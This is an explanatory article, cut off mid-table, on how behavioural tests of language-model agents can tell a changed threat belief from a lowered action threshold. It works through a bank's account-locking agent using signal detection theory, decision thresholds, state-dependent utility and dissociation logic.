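# Telling changed threat beliefs from changed action thresholds in behavioural tests of language models

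## Two reasons a model may act more often against a threat

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Developers now connect such models to software tools, so a model sometimes acts as well as answers. It may block a payment, refuse a request or report a user. People call a model with such tools an agent. Some of these actions make sense only if something has gone wrong or soon will, and anyone who deploys an agent wants to know how readily it takes them. The standard way to find out is a behavioural evaluation. Researchers write a set of situations, run the model on each (often many times, because the output varies) and record what it does, without examining its internal workings.

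What they get is a rate, and a rate can go up for quite different reasons.

Suppose an online bank uses an agent that reads each account's recent log of sign-ins, password changes and transfers, and either locks the account or leaves it open. The bank updates the model and, to check the update, runs last month's 1,000 accounts through both versions. The old version locks 20 accounts and the new version locks 40. Both versions read the same logs, so the increase must come from a change in the model.

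The new version may rate the danger higher. A model's threat belief is the probability it in effect assigns to a danger being real in the case before it. Suppose a log shows a sign-in from a new country followed by a password reset. The old version treats this as a 30% chance of theft, and the new one treats it as 60%. If both versions lock an account when the chance of theft reaches 50%, only the new one will lock this account.

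Or perhaps the new version acts on less. The threat probability at which a model starts to take a given action is its action threshold for that action, and where it ought to sit depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Here both versions put the chance of theft at 30%, but the old one locked at 50% and the new one locks at 25%. It is the same log and the same lock, and nothing about the lock shows which story is true. (A whole table of locks can leave the matter just as open.)

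A third possibility, easily confused with these two, is that the agent's sensitivity has changed, meaning it has become better or worse at telling thieves from customers on holiday. Suppose thieves controlled 40 of the 1,000 accounts, and the old version locked 20 accounts, of which 16 were stolen and 4 were harmless. If the new version locks 36 stolen accounts and still only 4 harmless ones, it has become better at telling them apart. If it instead locks 24 stolen accounts and 16 harmless ones, it stops more thieves but also locks out more customers.

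Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no decisions on noisy evidence, measures how well a model separates real cases from harmless ones. This sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the evidence that real cases produce and the evidence that harmless cases produce, in units of their spread. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a study of when language models act, gives the simplest estimate: d' = z(H) − z(FA). H is the share of real cases in which the model acts, FA is the share of harmless cases in which it acts, and z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. The old version scores 2.4. The version that catches 36 real cases and 4 harmless ones scores 3.9. The version that catches 24 real cases and 16 harmless ones scores 2.4, so it separates the two kinds of account as well as the old version did but locks accounts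 more readily. A model's criterion is the point on the evidence scale at which it starts to act, and both an inflated threat belief and a lowered action threshold move that point.

The distinction is much older than language models. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, describe a commuter who looks out of the window each morning and decides whether to cycle or drive. It rains on half of all days. A right choice earns 100 points and a wrong one loses 50, so she should drive once the chance of rain reaches 50%. If the loss from cycling in the rain rises to 90 points, their figure for heavy rain, she should drive once the chance reaches about 44%, even though rain is no more likely than before. If rain becomes more common instead, she will also drive more, because she expects rain more often. Neither change improves her ability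 to tell from the sky whether it will rain.

### Why the cause matters

Customers are locked out either way, but the two causes need different remedies. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses the case of a medical agent that fails to ask a patient follow-up questions. The agent may be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it may in effect treat questions as a burden on the patient, and a developer who knows which can design a remedy to fit. For the bank, an inflated threat belief calls for better information about how rare theft is and how a customer's holiday appears in a log. A low threshold calls for clear instructions about the harm a wrongful lock does, or for a rule that a human confirms each lock. Neither remedy fixes poor sensitivity, because an agent that can't distinguish thieves from customers will lock out fewer of both if it is told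 to lock less.

Either wrong repair brings the number of locks back to 20 but leaves the agent with wrong risk estimates. If the belief is inflated and the bank just orders fewer locks, the same inflated estimate still feeds into fraud reports and credit decisions. If the threshold is low and the bank retrains the agent to treat theft as rarer, the agent's risk estimates become too low everywhere, and this offsets the low threshold only when the agent decides whether to lock.

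That asymmetry suggests a test. A belief about theft should feed every action that depends on theft, and a threshold belongs to one action. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, build this into a statistical model. For each case they posit one hidden number z between 0 and 1, the degree of belief, and give each yes-or-no action j its own curve:

logit Pr(action j | z) = α_j + β_j · logit(z)

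The logit of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). The threshold for action j is the value of z at which the model is as likely to act as not, which is the inverse logit of −α_j/β_j. With β_j = 2, raising α_j from 0 to 2.2 lowers the threshold from 50% to 25%. The number z appears in the curve for every action, whereas α for locking appears only in the curve for locking.

Suppose the bank's agent has more options. It can text the customer a warning when its threat belief reaches 20%, lock the account at 50% and refer the case to the police at 80%. It can also raise a spending limit, which is sensible only when the account is safe. A higher threat belief predicts more warnings, locks and referrals, and fewer raised limits. A lower threshold for locking predicts only more locks. The comparison needs many accounts, because a single log may not show the difference. In the log where belief rose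 from 30% to 60%, the agent had already passed the threshold for a warning and had not reached the one for a referral, so only the lock changed, as it would have if the locking threshold had fallen.

An increase across several protective actions is evidence that the agent believes more strongly in the threat, while an increase in only one is evidence of a lower threshold for that action. Either inference can be wrong. An update might lower the thresholds for every protective action at once and leave beliefs unchanged. Or belief in the threat might rise without increasing the number of warnings, because the agent already texts everyone who signs in from a new device, whatever the risk. The strength of the evidence depends on how plausible these alternatives are for the agent being tested.

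### What "belief" and "willingness" can mean for a model

None of this requires the agent to worry about thieves. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a thermostat, which plausibly represents that the room is at 60 degrees and aims at 70. He calls such states generalized propositional attitudes, which relate a system to a claim about the world whether or not the system has a mind. If the boiler runs more than it did last winter, either the sensor reads low or somebody turned up the dial, and we can ask which without deciding whether thermostats think.

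In a language model, as in a thermostat, "threat belief" and "willingness" are names for roles. Threat belief is whatever state rises with signs of danger and affects the outputs that should depend on danger. Willingness is whatever sets how high that state must be before the model takes a given action. Unlike a thermostat's sensor and dial, the parts of a model that fill these roles are not visible.

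Accounts differ on what a system must have inside it to fill the belief role. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give a lenient account, on which a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having one predicts what it does. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, require an internal state that meets four requirements, each a matter of degree. For the bank's agent, accuracy means that the state is generally higher for stolen accounts. Coherence means that the state stays the same when a log is reworded without changing its content. Uniformity means that one method of reading the state works for both savings accounts and email accounts. Use means that the agent's output depends on the state. Herrmann and Levinstein add that the output also depends on other things, and willingness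 to act is one of them. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that a wide range of theories of belief would allow language agents to have beliefs and desires.

Even the lenient view needs constraints, or it could explain any behaviour. Smolin and Wilder note that one real number can encode any behaviour if the curves linking it to actions are flexible enough, so they require the chance of acting to move in only one direction as belief rises. Yamin and colleagues similarly let an agent's preferences depend on the action and the true state of the world, but not on the particular input. Otherwise, one could explain every account lock by saying that the agent wanted to lock that specific account.

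A test also has to specify whose belief it measures. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) considers several candidates, including the model as a whole, the model as it runs in one conversation, and the persona it adopts there. The distinction matters in banking because the same network might play a courteous account manager under one set of instructions and a suspicious fraud investigator under another. An update that makes it act more like the investigator could change both beliefs and thresholds. In practice, "the new version's threat belief" has to mean the belief in fresh conversations under stated instructions.

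### The sceptical view

A model may have no single state that serves as its threat belief or its action threshold. Smith and colleagues describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which any two help to predict the third. An observer has a fair idea of what an animal wants, and so can infer its beliefs from its actions. With a language model, the observer sees only the actions and is unsure of both the beliefs and the goals. Smith and colleagues also argue that context changes a model's beliefs far more easily than a person's, and that it is hard to distinguish a changed belief from role-play.

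Some behaviour may be a reflex. The update could have taught the bank's agent to lock whenever the words "new device" appear in a log, in which case the agent has no threat estimate or action threshold for the update to change. A pattern in behaviour could also be real without any particular internal feature producing it. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks. An opponent can exploit this habit, but the program may contain no feature for discovered attacks, because it finds each one through a new search. Herrmann and Levinstein allow for an intermediate case, in which a model tracks truth by different means in different domains and has no unified belief state. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) questions why anyone should call an internal representation a belief if it doesn't guide behaviour steadily from one prompt to the next.

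Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, question how confidence is measured. Researchers can ask the model for a number, ask the same question a hundred times and count the answers, or read off the probability that the network assigns to the word "True". Keeling and Street argue that models may well have degrees of confidence, but that all these methods may still generally get them wrong. A figure of 70% from the bank's agent could be a phrase learned in training, with no connection to the locks. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) separately records what a model states when asked and which action it selects through a tool.

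These objections are serious, but the question is still worth asking because much of what they claim can be tested. If a trivial rewording of the logs changes the agent's behaviour unpredictably, or if no single number predicts both its warnings and its locks, then "belief" is the wrong word for this agent and the choice between belief and threshold no longer applies. An adequate test must be able to show this too.

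### Opening the model up

People who have access to the network itself can use evidence from inside it as well as from its behaviour. A prompt enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the network computes a vector, or long list of numbers, for every token, and this vector is called an activation. Laubrock (2026) explains in *Represented but misread* that each position can draw on earlier positions but not on later ones, and that the answer comes from the last position after the final layer. When the bank's prompt gives the log first and then asks whether to lock, any information in the log that affects the answer has to be carried forward to that last position.

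Activations belong to a single run, while the weights, the numbers the network applies to every input, stay the same between runs. Chalmers matches activations to active judgments and weights to standing beliefs. For example, the belief that thieves tend to reset passwords would be stored in the weights, while the judgment that a particular account is probably stolen would appear in the activations.

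A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property from activations, the numbers a network computes from its input. The bank's engineers could train one on accounts whose true status they know. Suppose its reading for the holiday-or-theft log rose from 30% to 60% with the update, and the engineers had checked that the probe still worked on the new version. That would favour a changed belief, but not decisively, because a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use in its decision. Laubrock separates encoding a property from reading it out into an answer, and a fault in the readout can prevent a well-encoded threat from affecting whether the model locks the account.

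Steering tests influence directly. Researchers add a chosen vector to the model's activations while it runs and see what changes. The engineers might subtract the average activation for harmless accounts from the average for stolen ones, then add the difference as the agent reads a new log. If the agent locked more accounts, the increase would show that this direction can affect locking, but not whether it represents an estimate of theft or a readiness to lock. To begin to distinguish these, the engineers would also have to look at the warnings, referrals and spending limits.

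Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by continuing its training on further examples, such as dialogues to imitate or pairs of answers with the better one marked. The bank's update may have been only fine-tuning. Researchers can also use fine-tuning as an experiment. They might train one copy of the agent on documents that describe account theft as common, train another on examples of locking accounts sooner at the same stated risk, and compare how the two behave. The documents are meant to change the agent's belief about the threat, and the examples its threshold for acting, but either kind of training can easily change other things too.

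## Why a rate of action cannot identify its cause

In the bank's test, the old version locked accounts 20 times and the new version 40 times. These totals don't identify the cause of the difference, and neither would a much longer record of locks. The explanation begins with when an agent should lock an account.

### Where the threshold comes from

Let p be the agent's threat belief for one account. Locking a harmless account costs F, the price of a false alarm, which here covers a stranded customer and a call to the help desk. Leaving a stolen account open costs L, the loss from an ignored threat. Correct choices cost nothing. Locking is a mistake only if the account is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F. The expected cost of leaving the account open is pL. Locking is cheaper when pL is greater than (1 − p)F, which means when

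p > F / (F + L)

If a needless lock and an ignored theft each cost $100, the agent should lock when the probability of theft, p, is above 0.5. If an ignored theft costs $400 instead, the threshold falls to 0.2, and at $900 it falls to 0.1. The rule is simpler in odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. The agent should lock when p/(1 − p) > F/L, where F is the cost of a needless lock and L is the cost of an ignored theft.

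Rewards for correct choices fit the same formula, provided that F and L each measure the full difference in value between the right choice and the wrong one. For the commuter in Lynn and colleagues' example, F is 150 (the 50 points she loses plus the 100 she fails to gain) and L in heavy rain is 190, which gives her threshold of 44%.

In *The Subtleties of Error Management*, McKay and Efferson (2010) derive the same threshold for someone whose choices are noisy, and point out that it falls fastest when the two mistakes are almost equally bad. Raising L from F to 2F lowers the threshold from 0.50 to 0.33, while raising it from 9F to 10F lowers the threshold only from 0.100 to 0.091. An update that slightly changes how an agent weighs two similarly bad mistakes could therefore produce many more locks.

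### The same locks from either change

Suppose the old version treated the two mistakes as equally bad and so locked an account at a theft probability of 0.5. One possible update multiplies the odds of theft by 4 for every account and leaves the threshold unchanged. This would happen if the agent came to think theft was more common, raising its starting estimate from 2% of accounts to about 7.5%. By Bayes' rule, the odds after reading a log are the odds before reading it multiplied by the strength of the evidence in the log, so quadrupling the starting odds quadruples the final odds, whatever the log contains.

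Another possible update lowers the threshold to 0.2 and leaves every belief unchanged. The table compares the two updates for six accounts, counting a belief equal to the threshold as a lock.

| Old threat belief | Belief after odds × 4 | Lock if beliefs rise and the threshold stays at 0.5? | Lock if beliefs stay and the threshold falls to 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.17 | No | No |
| 0.10 | 0.31 | No | No |
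| 0.20 | 0.50 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.30 | 0.63 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.80 | 0.94 | Yes | Yes |

Both updates lock exactly the accounts that the old version rated at 0.2 or more. If an update multiplies the odds by k, the agent locks when k · p/(1 − p) reaches F/L, or equivalently when p/(1 − p) reaches F/(kL). The choice therefore depends on k, L and F only through the product kL/F. If this product has quadrupled, the agent may put the odds of theft four times higher or give theft four times the weight. It may also put the odds eight times higher and give theft half the weight. Running the test on a million accounts would estimate the product more precisely but would not separate k from L/F.

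An account-by-account record rules out some explanations. A lower threshold only adds locks, and it adds them in order, starting with the accounts that came closest to a lock before. The bank can find that order by running the old version many times on each log and counting how often it locks the account. If the new version leaves open some accounts that the old one reliably locked, or if nearly all the extra locks involve a new device, a lower threshold can't be the whole explanation. This inference relies on Yamin and colleagues' constraint that an agent's preferences don't vary from one log to the next. The uniform increase in odds is hard to distinguish from a lower threshold because it leaves the order unchanged.

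The randomness in a model's choices might also seem to help. In McKay and Efferson's model, the chance of taking the protective action is

1 / (1 + exp{λ[(1 − p)F − pL]})

where λ sets how closely choices follow expected costs. Take an account that the old version rated at 0.5 and locked half the time, and let λF be 4. If L quadruples, the agent locks this account 99.8% of the time. If the odds quadruple instead, it does so only 92% of the time. With enough runs the bank could tell those rates apart. But under the curves that Smolin and Wilder use, in which the log-odds of acting rise in a straight line with the log-odds of the threat, the two updates give identical rates for every account. Locks alone don't show which kind of noise the agent has, so any separation achieved this way comes from an assumption about noise.

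### What signal detection can separate

Signal detection theory does split a change in behaviour into two parts, though they aren't belief and threshold. Sensitivity is the familiar d' = z(H) − z(FA), from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate FA. Dong and colleagues pair it with the standard formula for the criterion:

c = −(z(H) + z(FA)) / 2

The value c gives the criterion's position relative to the midpoint between harmless and real cases. A positive c means the model is reluctant to act, and a negative c means it acts readily.

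Suppose the bank builds a test set in which half the accounts are stolen. The old version locks 84% of the stolen accounts and 16% of the harmless ones. Since z(0.84) is about 0.99 and z(0.16) about −0.99, d' is 1.99 and c is 0. The new version locks 93% and 31%. The z values are now 1.48 and −0.50, so d' is 1.97 and c is −0.49. The new version separates stolen accounts from harmless ones about as well as the old one did, but its criterion has moved about half a unit towards locking.

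A lower threshold would explain this change, but so would a stronger belief that accounts are stolen. We can place the agent's evidence about each account on a line, where harmless accounts cluster around −1 and stolen ones around +1, each with a spread of 1. The old version locks everything above 0. Moving the cut-off down to −0.5 gives the new rates of 93% and 31%. Leaving the cut-off at 0 and adding 0.5 to the evidence from every account gives the same rates, because the clusters move to −0.5 and 1.5, and H and FA depend only on how far the clusters are from the cut-off. From these rates, the bank can't tell whether the agent's probability threshold fell from 0.50 to 0.27 or the odds it assigns to theft rose by a factor of 2.7.

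*Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases* (Witt, Taylor and colleagues, 2015) shows this with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer when the tails at its ends point outwards than when they point inwards. Witt and colleagues simulated ten observers who each judged 1,000 lines, either 5 cm or 7 cm long, and called a line "long" if it looked longer than 6 cm. The tails made each line look 13% longer or shorter. The observers' rule never changed, so the bias was purely perceptual, yet it changed c and not d'. A second simulation, with accurate perception and a shifted rule, produced values of c and d' similar to those from the first.

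Researchers have often missed that a change in perception can shift the bias measure c. Witt and colleagues discuss an experiment in which people watch two discs move towards each other and are more likely to see them bounce if a sound plays as they meet. An earlier team found that the sound changed c but not the sensitivity measure d', and concluded that it affected the viewers' decisions rather than their perception. The results would have been the same if the sound had made every pair of discs look more like a bounce. Some introductory guides to signal detection encourage this mistake by describing c as the observer's strategy.

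The exception is a bias that changes how real threats look but not how harmless cases look, which does change d'. For the bank's agent, adding 0.5 to the evidence from stolen accounts alone would raise d' by 0.5. The c defined above would fall by 0.25 even with the same cut-off, because it is measured from the midpoint between the two clusters, and the midpoint would move. Witt and colleagues say that c reflects only the decision rule in this case, but that isn't true under this definition. The false-alarm rate is the better guide here because it would not change.

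The exception is also of little use for testing language models, because it suits experiments in which a signal is either present or absent, such as a faint tone that plays on only some trials. Even a harmless account has a log of sign-ins and transfers that an agent can read as more or less suspicious, so an update that inflates suspicion will probably inflate it for harmless accounts too. The value of c also depends on more than suspicion and thresholds. Dong and colleagues note that it includes any preference for one answer word, such as "No", regardless of the evidence.

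Even the split between sensitivity and criterion rests on assumptions that language models can break. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested three small open models on factual questions over 168,000 trials. He varied temperature, which controls the randomness of word choice, and predicted that it would shift the criterion but not sensitivity. He measured evidence as the average log-probability the model assigned to the words of its own answer. As temperature rose from 0.1 to 2.0, the criterion shifted as predicted, but measured sensitivity also rose in all six combinations of model and question set. The models hadn't become more knowledgeable, and one model's accuracy fell from 59% to 34%. Higher temperature had changed the answers and spread out the evidence scores, which made right and wrong answers easier to tell apart by score.

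Cacioli also found that the evidence for correct answers varied more than the evidence for wrong ones in every condition. The spread for wrong answers was about 0.5 to 0.9 times the spread for correct ones, but the simple formulas for d' and c assume the two are equal. If this ratio were 0.6 for the bank's accounts, lowering the cut-off by one unit would reduce the calculated d' by 0.4 even though the agent's ability had not changed. A tester can check for this by measuring H and FA at several cut-offs.

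### What a second action adds

The agent's warnings can help separate the two explanations, and a worked case shows which accounts to look at. This time the assumed threshold for a warning is 0.1, since a needless text does little harm.

If the update multiplied the odds the agent assigns to theft by 4, its warnings must change along with its locks. The agent sends warnings at a belief of 0.1, or odds of 1 to 9, and it would now reach those odds on accounts it previously put at 1 to 36, a probability of about 0.027. It would start texting customers whose accounts it previously rated at 3%, 5% or 8%. If the update lowered only the threshold for locking, the agent would still start sending warnings at 0.1 and would not text those customers. The bank should therefore look at accounts previously rated between 0.027 and 0.1, where the two explanations make opposite predictions about warnings.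 The agent locks none of these accounts under either explanation, so they would seem uninformative in a test that recorded only locks.

Spending limits give a further check. If the agent raises limits only on accounts where it puts the probability of a threat below 0.05, and its odds of a threat then quadruple, it will raise fewer limits, because only accounts it used to put below about 0.013 will still qualify. An agent that had only become more inclined to use its tools would raise more limits.

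These comparisons can rule out a change confined to locking, such as a lower F because the agent no longer gives weight to angry calls from locked-out customers. A change in L is still possible, because the loss from an ignored theft enters the threshold for every action that protects against theft. If the agent comes to regard theft as four times as damaging, with its beliefs unchanged, the threshold for locking falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and the one for warnings from 0.1 to 0.027. The agent also raises limits less often, because the harm in raising a limit is a loss to theft too. The results for each action match those of the quadrupled odds.

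### When a threat changes what outcomes are worth

The table describes one agent facing one account in two ways. In the first, the agent believes theft is fairly unlikely and very damaging, and in the second, more likely and less damaging. Both descriptions predict exactly the same behaviour, and this remains true when more actions are added.

| Action | Cost if stolen, first description | Cost if stolen, second description | Cost if harmless, both | Expected cost at p = 0.2, first description | Expected cost at p = 0.5, second description |
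|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave open | 400 | 100 | 0 | 80 | 50 |
| Send a warning | 200 | 50 | 10 | 48 | 30 |
| Lock | 0 | 0 | 100 | 80 | 50 |

Every figure in the last column is five-eighths of the figure beside it. Under both descriptions, warning is the best choice, and leaving the account open and locking it tie for second. Dividing all the values in one state of the world by 4 and multiplying the odds of that state by 4 changes the expected value of every action by the same positive factor, so the ranking stays the same however many actions there are.

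Decision theorists met this problem when they tried to infer people's probabilities from their bets. Suppose a homeowner prefers a ticket that pays $1,000 if her house burns down this year to one that pays $1,000 if a fair die lands on six. She may think the chance of a fire is above one in six, or she may think a fire is quite unlikely but know that she would need the $1,000 much more after one. In the second case, theorists call her utility state-dependent, because the money's value to her depends on which state of the world occurs.

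The usual way to identify the belief is to assume that some outcomes are worth the same in every state. If $1,000 is worth the same to her with or without a house, her bets reveal her probability. A tester could try this on the bank's agent by offering it a choice between ten points if the account proves to be stolen and a lottery with a stated chance of ten points. If the agent chooses the lottery when the chance is 40% and the bet on the account when the chance is 20%, it puts the probability that the account is stolen between 20% and 40%.

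No choice can confirm the assumption, since the rescaled description fits the same choices. The probability we infer also depends on which outcomes we assume have constant value. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane made this point in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990) with prizes in two currencies. Suppose somebody is indifferent between winning a dollar if it rains and winning a dollar if it stays dry. If dollars have constant value to her, she thinks rain has a 50% chance. But suppose yen have constant value to her instead, and a dollar will buy 100 yen if it rains and 200 if it stays dry. Then the same indifference implies that she thinks rain has a two-thirds chance. Her choices don't show which currency to treat as constant. The difficulty is worse with a language model, because it is unclear whether points in a prompt are worth anything to it, let alone whether they are worth the same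 amount when a customer is being robbed as when no one is.

The bank can make a weaker assumption because it is comparing two versions of the agent and doesn't need to know either one's absolute belief. It has to assume only that the update didn't change the relative importance of theft. If that is true, changes in locks, warnings and spending limits in the predicted proportions reflect a change in belief. The assumption is reasonable if the update taught the agent about new kinds of fraud, but poor if it trained the agent to care more about protecting customers, which is an obvious alternative explanation for more locks.

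Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, also do without constant values. They add preferences under a hypothetical probability distribution over the states, and require the person's actual preferences to be consistent with them. For the bank's agent, the tester would ask what it would do if half of all such accounts were stolen. Because the question fixes the probability, the tester could learn from the answers how the agent weighs the outcomes, and then use those weights to infer its ordinary belief from its ordinary choices.

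Researchers disagree about how far this succeeds. *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) points out that the system depends on an arbitrary choice of auxiliary probability, so it doesn't guarantee a unique answer. The paper develops different axioms that do guarantee one. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) gives a related result using a second set of preferences, over lotteries whose prizes each combine a state and an outcome, such as a 10% chance of "stolen and left open" and a 90% chance of "harmless and locked". These preferences must agree with the ordinary ones within each state.

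Ordinary choices are not enough for any of these methods, which require the chooser to accept a probability set by someone else. A human can do this for the sake of argument, but a language model told that the chance of theft is 50% may still react to a suspicious log in the prompt. Its choice would then reflect a mixture of the stated probability and its own. Asking the model for its own probability avoids the hypothetical but requires trusting the model's report.

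Even where the theory guarantees that beliefs and utilities can be identified, they may be hard to estimate from data. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, fitted a statistical model to simulated choices by agents whose beliefs and utilities he had set. The model assumed that each consequence has a single value, the assumption at issue above. It recovered how consistently the agents chose the better option, with 90% intervals that contained the true figure in 45 of 50 runs. It estimated beliefs and utilities poorly, with wide intervals for both, because a change in one could nearly cancel a change in the other.

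Helzner then added choices among lotteries with stated probabilities. He proves that these choices determine the utilities if the lotteries are varied enough, and he checked that his were. At his sample sizes, the added choices narrowed the utility estimates by less than 1%. Other designs might narrow them more, and he doesn't claim that separation is impossible. But a tester who expects a few hundred extra prompts to separate beliefs from costs should first simulate the experiment with known values for both and check whether the analysis recovers them.

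### Biased beliefs or biased action

Evolutionary psychologists have a similar dispute about humans. According to error management theory, when one kind of mistake regularly does an animal more harm than another, natural selection favours behaviour that avoids the more harmful mistake, even if the animal then makes more mistakes in total. McKay and Efferson give the example of a winnower, a machine that blows chaff away from grain. Losing wheat costs the farmer more than keeping some chaff, so the operator turns the blower down. This adjustment doesn't involve overestimating how much wheat there is.

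Proponents of the theory also hold that damaging errors have given humans biased beliefs, and that a tendency to see threats or opportunities that aren't there may be a useful design. McKay and Efferson object that the evidence often shows only a bias in behaviour. They imagine a very attractive man for whom a missed opportunity is far worse than a slap in the face, so he approaches any woman he thinks is at least 1% likely to be interested. If 2% of women are interested and he knows it, he approaches every woman and 98% turn him down. He looks very overconfident even though his beliefs are accurate.

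McKay and Efferson's model extends the simple threshold formula to agents that are unsure whether the costs are unequal. Let q be the probability that they are. The threshold becomes 1/(2 − q + qL/F), where L/F is the cost ratio if they are unequal. An agent that is certain an ignored theft costs four times as much as a wrongful lock has a threshold of 0.2. An agent that sees a one-in-three chance that theft costs ten times as much, and otherwise thinks the two mistakes equally bad, has the same threshold. More locks could come from a higher p, a higher q or a higher L/F, and one of these could fall if the others rose enough. McKay and Efferson conclude that behaviour leaves the underlying cognition "radically underdetermined".

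The theory can still make a distinctive claim, that selection favours false beliefs, but only with the extra premise that something prevents the animal from holding accurate beliefs and weighing costs separately. Without such a limit, accurate beliefs and a low threshold for action would produce the same behaviour.

Training a language model raises the same issue. If a developer penalises missed thefts heavily and scores only locks, an inflated belief and a lower threshold reduce the penalty equally well, so the score doesn't favour learning either one. If the developer also scores warnings, spending limits and fraud estimates, each with its own penalties, an inflated belief will cause errors in some of them, so accurate beliefs with separate thresholds score better. Broad training therefore makes an inflated belief a somewhat less likely explanation, although training seldom finds the ideal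 solution.

So far we have assumed that the agent pursues its goals sensibly, apart from some noise. Armstrong and Mindermann dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They describe behaviour as the product of a reward function, which encodes what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions, possibly badly. Many different pairs produce identical behaviour. The bank's agent could be a flawless planner that wants to lock exactly the accounts it locks. It could have no wants and follow a fixed rule. It could even want the opposite of what it seems to want, and always choose the action that serves its wants worst. Even if we knew what the agent would do in every situation, we couldn't tell which of these was true.

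When several explanations fit the same behaviour, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. "It wants to do whatever it does" takes hardly more code than the behaviour itself. A realistic account has to specify how the behaviour divides into goals and particular human-like failings, so it will probably be longer. A preference for simplicity therefore tends to favour absurd explanations. They conclude that the observer has to make assumptions about the agent that can't be inferred from its behaviour.

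Those assumptions can be modest for most purposes. The bank can easily rule out an agent that wants customers robbed and plans perversely, because it knows how and why the developer trained the agent. Telling an inflated belief from a greater concern about theft is much harder this way, since both descriptions are sensible and ordinary training could produce either.

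## What a dissociation proves, and what it assumes about internal structure

Psychologists who want to separate two hidden causes often change one thing at a time and watch which measurements respond. When a manipulation changes one measure and leaves another unchanged, they call the result a dissociation. If a second manipulation does the reverse, the result is a double dissociation. Neuropsychologists, who study how brain injuries affect thinking, have relied on double dissociations for decades. If one patient reads concrete words such as "spoon" much better than abstract words such as "truth", and another patient has the opposite problem, they might conclude that the brain handles the two sorts of word separately.

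For the bank's agent, the two measures could be its elicited probability, which is the chance of theft it gives when asked, and its rate of locking. The argument would go like this:

1. Manipulation A changes the reported probabilities and leaves the locks unchanged.
2. Manipulation B changes the locks and leaves the reported probabilities unchanged.
3. If a single internal cause determined both measures, anything that changed one would change the other.
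4. So the reports and the locks depend on at least partly separate causes.

A dissociation doesn't show what the two causes are, so calling one the threat belief and the other the action threshold requires further assumptions.

### What the argument takes for granted

One assumption is selective influence, meaning that a manipulation acts on only one underlying cause. Suppose the bank tells its agent that a customer whose account is wrongly locked may miss a rent payment. The bank means to raise F, the cost of a false alarm. But the agent may infer from this that wrongful locks are common, and so that theft is rarer than it had thought. Prompts that mention costs can easily change beliefs too, and the agent would lock fewer accounts whether F or its belief about theft had changed.

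Each measure should also reflect mainly one cause, but the lock rate reflects both belief and threshold. Changing the threshold should affect only the lock rate, while changing the belief should affect both the reports and the lock rate, so the dissociation should run in only one direction. A manipulation that raised the reports without changing the lock rate would be a reason to doubt that the reports express the belief behind the locks.

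A tester can get closer to a true double dissociation by replacing the lock rate with the reported probability at which the agent locks half the time. Suppose documents about fraud raise the average report from 20% to 35% and leave this halfway point at 50%. An instruction to lock sooner then moves the halfway point to 25% and leaves the average report at 20%. This is what separate changes in belief and threshold should look like. But the halfway point is only as good as the reports. If an update merely taught the agent to state half the probability it used to state, the halfway point would fall from 50% to 25% although the agent locked exactly the same accounts as before. (The average report would halve as well, which should make the tester suspicious.)

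Both premises also include a claim that something did not change, which is harder to establish than a change. If an agent never locks any of the test accounts, the test can't reveal a fall in its tendency to lock them. Even when the locking rate is well away from 0% and 100%, small tests often miss real changes. Suppose the bank runs one log 100 times before an update and 100 times after it, and the true rate of locking rises from 20% to 30%. A standard test at the 5% level will detect the rise only about 37% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes roughly 300 runs before the update and 300 after. If the bank sees 20 locks in the first 100 runs and 22 in the second, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 9 percentage points to a rise of 13, so they don't establish that the rate stayed the same.

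Comparing a new model with several older ones raises a related difficulty. *Wanted* (2003), on how to define dissociations in single patients, criticises the common practice of treating the average and spread of a small control group as if they were known exactly. If a developer has only five older versions as controls, the new version has to score about 3 standard deviations from their average to count as unusual at the 5% level, rather than the usual 2.

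Finally, both tests must draw on the same internal state. Testers often ask for a probability in one conversation and offer the lock in another. Activations at each position depend only on the text up to that point, so the bank can keep the activations over the log the same by putting identical instructions and the identical log first, and the question or the offer last. If one prompt opens by calling the agent a risk analyst and the other by calling it an account manager, the agent processes the log differently from the start, and a dissociation might reflect only the difference in persona. Even when everything before the question or the offer is identical, the network may use the log differently once it reaches that point.

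### One cause that looks like two

Premise 3 is false as it stands. Dunn and Kirsner (1988) pointed out in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes* that a single process can produce both single and double dissociations when the two measures respond to it over different parts of its range.

Suppose the bank's agent has one hidden level of suspicion, s, and nothing else varies. The tester records how often the agent remarks that a log looks suspicious and how often it locks the account:

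share of runs with a remark = 1 / (1 + exp{−2(s + 2)})

share of runs with a lock = 1 / (1 + exp{−2(s − 2)})

Remarks and locks both increase with s, but the agent makes remarks at much lower levels of suspicion than it needs for a lock. The tester starts with a log for which s is 0. Manipulation A adds a note that the customer has booked a holiday, which lowers s to −2. Manipulation B adds a large transfer to a stranger, which raises s to 2.

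| Condition | Hidden suspicion | Runs with a remark | Runs with a lock |
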